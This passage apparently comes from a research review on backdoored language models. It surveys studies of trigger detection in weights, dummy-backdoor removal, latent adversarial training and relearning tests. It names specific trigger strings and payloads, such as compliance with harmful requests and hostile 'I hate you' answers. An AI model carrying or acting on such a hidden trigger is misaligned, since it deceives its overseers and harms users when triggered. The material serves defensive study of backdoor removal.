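The researchers also tested incomplete triggers made of randomly chosen tokens from the tag, and these often worked. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models usually needed at least three tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models responded less often to incomplete tags. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

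So detectors for the same tag can start out quite imprecise, which leaves room for adversarial training to make them more precise. The same backdoor recipe also produced detectors of very different precision in different models, which supports the installation view. Unlike the Llama-2 reconstruction, these models provide near-miss prompts for repeating the 2024 experiment.

### A trace in the weights

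Training a network to detect a trigger should change the weights that read the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for such a change without running the suspect model. The backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

Khilar's method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect model, which gives a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. For each token k in the vocabulary, it then computes

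σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the token's usual internal representation at that layer and the average runs over the matrices that read it. A large σ means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot. Harmless fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, and two unrelated harmless runs gave scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its typical score across harmless runs.

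Khilar's scan of the early layers ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, across two families of models. But when Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scanned weights therefore contain a trace of the trigger, but the backdoor hardly depends on them. One reason may be that the scan reads only some of the matrices, in every second layer, so the other early weights could keep the backdoor working.

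Further tests support this. Resetting any four neighbouring layers did not remove the behaviour, but resetting enough layers from the start of the network did. This took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. The network therefore seems to recognise the trigger early, as in the Gaperon models, but with several layers able to do so.

If larger models are similar, removing a detector would be a large change, while making it more precise might be a small one. That favours Hubinger's hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out another small change, such as cutting the connection between the detector and the payload. The trace is also weak evidence of whether a backdoor still works. The trigger still ranked first in one model that had lost its backdoor after Khilar retrained some of its layers on clean data. None of the models had more than about 500 million parameters, and all learnt the same artificial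 task.

### Different triggers, one route to the payload

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, report evidence that is harder to reconcile with the detector view. They installed pairs of backdoors with different triggers but the same payload, compliance with harmful requests. The triggers were odd words, a literary style such as Shakespeare's, or a particular sentence structure. They measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's internal activity.

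In the early layers, the changes caused by two triggers could differ considerably. From the middle layers onwards, they became much more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. Separate detectors apparently feed into a similar later process, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity may reflect the similar answers.

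They turned this into a way for a developer to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The developer installs a second backdoor that produces the same behaviour but has a known "dummy" trigger, then trains the model to answer properly when the dummy trigger appears, using data that never includes the unknown trigger.

| Unknown trigger (Llama-3.1-8B) | Harmful answers at first | After training on refusals without a trigger | After installing and removing the dummy |
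|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The correction for the dummy trigger carried over to a trigger that the model never saw in that training. The model could have learnt the narrow solution of ignoring only the dummy trigger, like learning to ignore talk of deployment in 2024. Training carries over similarly in the second toy model, because training on one prompt weakens a stage that the other prompt also depends on.

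A correction that strengthened refusals in general could explain part of this result, but the method also worked for a payload closer to "I hate you". Before the same treatment, a backdoored Mistral model began its answers with "You are stupid" on every prompt containing a random-string trigger. Afterwards, it did so on 1.5% of them. The dummy trigger had never set off this payload before the researchers installed it.

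Correcting one trigger affected others here, while correcting near-misses in 2024 did not. One reason may be that the dummy trigger set off the payload most or all of the time, while the near-misses did so much less often, so the dummy trigger may have used the shared route more fully. Iwahana and colleagues also used supervised training and mostly low-rank adapters, and the follow-up to the Llama replication found that backdoors trained with such adapters were easier to remove. But their method also worked on a fully fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters. The installation view is compatible with all these differences, but the detector view needs an explanation of why sharpening the detector was not the easier option here as well.

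The payload had to match, since a dummy backdoor for insults did not reliably remove one for harmful answers. Huang and colleagues likewise found that corrections can spread between backdoors. When they installed up to four backdoors in one model and trained one away, the others disappeared too in 52 of 60 cases. They also found traces of trigger recognition in a model that had stopped misbehaving, which fits their conclusion that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable.

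### Training against internal perturbations

Red-team prompts can trigger the hidden behaviour only through text. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activity directly, so the developer doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed a version that targets a specific kind of misbehaviour.

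Let x be a prompt, y a good answer and ỹ a bad one. The first part of the model, f, turns the prompt into internal activity, and the second part, g, turns that activity into an answer. A perturbation δ is a list of numbers added to the activity. The loss L takes an answer and is low when the model favours that answer. Each round of training has two steps.

1. In the inner step, the weights stay fixed while a search finds the perturbation that most favours the bad answer: choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the length of δ at most ε.
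2. In the outer step, the perturbation stays in place while an update changes the weights to favour the good answer: change θ, the weights of f and g, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The search starts again in the next round, because the updated model may have a different weak point. The limit ε stops the perturbation from overwhelming the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt tokens, at four layers spread through the network, and mix in ordinary training to keep the model useful.

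The first toy model shows why this could work even though training on near-misses fails. In that model, the tag's weight received no gradient because the tag never appeared. Suppose the three features instead represent internal activity, and the search starts from an ordinary prompt, (0, 0, 0), with ε = 1. The payload's logit rises fastest in the direction of the weights (3.8, 10.2, 0), so the search yields δ = (0.35, 0.94, 0), which raises the payload rate from 0.25% to 99%. Most of the perturbation is in the tag feature, so the tag's weight now gets the largest correction.

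Suppose training continues until even the worst perturbation produces the payload only 1% of the time. With the constant fixed at −6, the tag's weight falls from 10.2 to 1.3, and the payload rate at the true trigger falls to 1.5%. With ε = 0.25, that rate is still 77% after the same procedure. How well the method works therefore depends on the size of the perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this setting mattered, as did the choice of layers and data.

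### Removing backdoors without the trigger

The experiment compared two ways of training five backdoored language models from an earlier study by Rando and colleagues. Each model gave harmful answers when a certain string appeared. The baseline was DPO on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step. The other method was DPO under latent perturbations. In both cases, the developer knows roughly what the misbehaviour looks like but doesn't know the trigger.

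They also repeated both methods using a red team's guesses at the triggers. A separate model scored the answers for safety (higher is safer). The table gives the average scores for four of the backdoors with the true trigger present.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with perturbations | DPO with guessed triggers | DPO with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
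| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |

Plain DPO made the fifth backdoor, CalatheaOrnata, slightly stronger. Its score was about −12.7 with or without guessed triggers, but 2.43 when the researchers combined the guesses with perturbations.

Plain DPO with guessed triggers resembles the near-miss training of 2024. The guesses clearly helped with two backdoors but made little difference to the other three. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report how the models responded to the guessed triggers, so the small effect on those three could be due to trigger narrowing or just weak training. Either way, perturbing the models' internal activity worked far better than adding approximate triggers to the prompts.

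The triggers still had some effect after DPO with perturbations. The models in the table scored around 4 without the trigger, but between 0 and 2.8 with it. Three of them still scored higher with the trigger than the original model did without it. The exception was ILoveAppleJuice, which scored 3.95 without the trigger and 0.00 with it.

These results suggest that near-miss prompts don't sufficiently activate the path from the trigger to the payload. That could be because the detector filters them out, or because the correction changes too few internal directions. The results don't show which part of the path latent training changed. The updates could have weakened the detector, cut its connection to the payload, or added a block that covers more prompts.

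### Suppressed or erased?

In their introduction, Sheshadri and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, but they later say they haven't confirmed that it removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. They also did not retrain the repaired models to see whether the backdoors came back, a test Min and colleagues ran on image classifiers.

Sheshadri and colleagues did run a relearning test in a different experiment, on models trained to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. Retraining on two examples for up to 20 iterations recovered an average of 74.7% of the performance lost to ordinary unlearning methods, and 59.9% when the unlearning included latent training. Perturbations made the change more durable, but most of the knowledge was still easy to recover, as the wrapper view would predict. It is unknown whether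 the same is true of the backdoors.

Later results for this kind of method are mixed. Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR, a 2024 method by Zeng and colleagues that also trains against internal perturbations. On the Llama model, BEEAR reduced the rate of harmful answers to 8.1% for the random-string trigger, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The rate was still 16.2% for the sentence-structure trigger and 58.6% for the Shakespearean-style trigger. Iwahana and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and their main experiments don't include a retraining test for either method.

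### Before and after adversarial training

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tracked how a backdoor's trigger detector changes during adversarial training on prompts that nearly match the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares a model's internal activity before and after a different repair, which edits the weights so that the network can no longer write along a direction associated with the backdoor. In a Gemma model with a trigger that made it refuse requests, the edit made activity in the later layers on triggered prompts indistinguishable from activity on untriggered ones. The activity linked to refusal remained on harmful prompts.

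That result fits the idea that a few directions can carry a backdoor's effect, and that these can be separate from the directions for ordinary refusals. But editing a network directly doesn't show how gradient descent would change it.

A model like Bullwinkel and colleagues' would allow a direct test. Researchers could save a copy of the model, train the original on incomplete versions of the tag until the payload stopped appearing, and compare the two. If training narrowed the detector, the signal for upcoming misbehaviour should fade on incomplete tags but stay strong on the full tag. If training instead added a block after the detector, the signal should remain on both, even though the model answers incomplete tags politely.

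Researchers could then use activation patching to test whether the change in the signal matters. They would run the earlier copy of the model on an incomplete tag that used to set off the payload, then insert its middle-layer activity into the trained model. If training had changed only the detector in the early layers, the later layers should still turn that activity into "I hate you". If training had blocked the payload in the later layers, the answer should stay polite.
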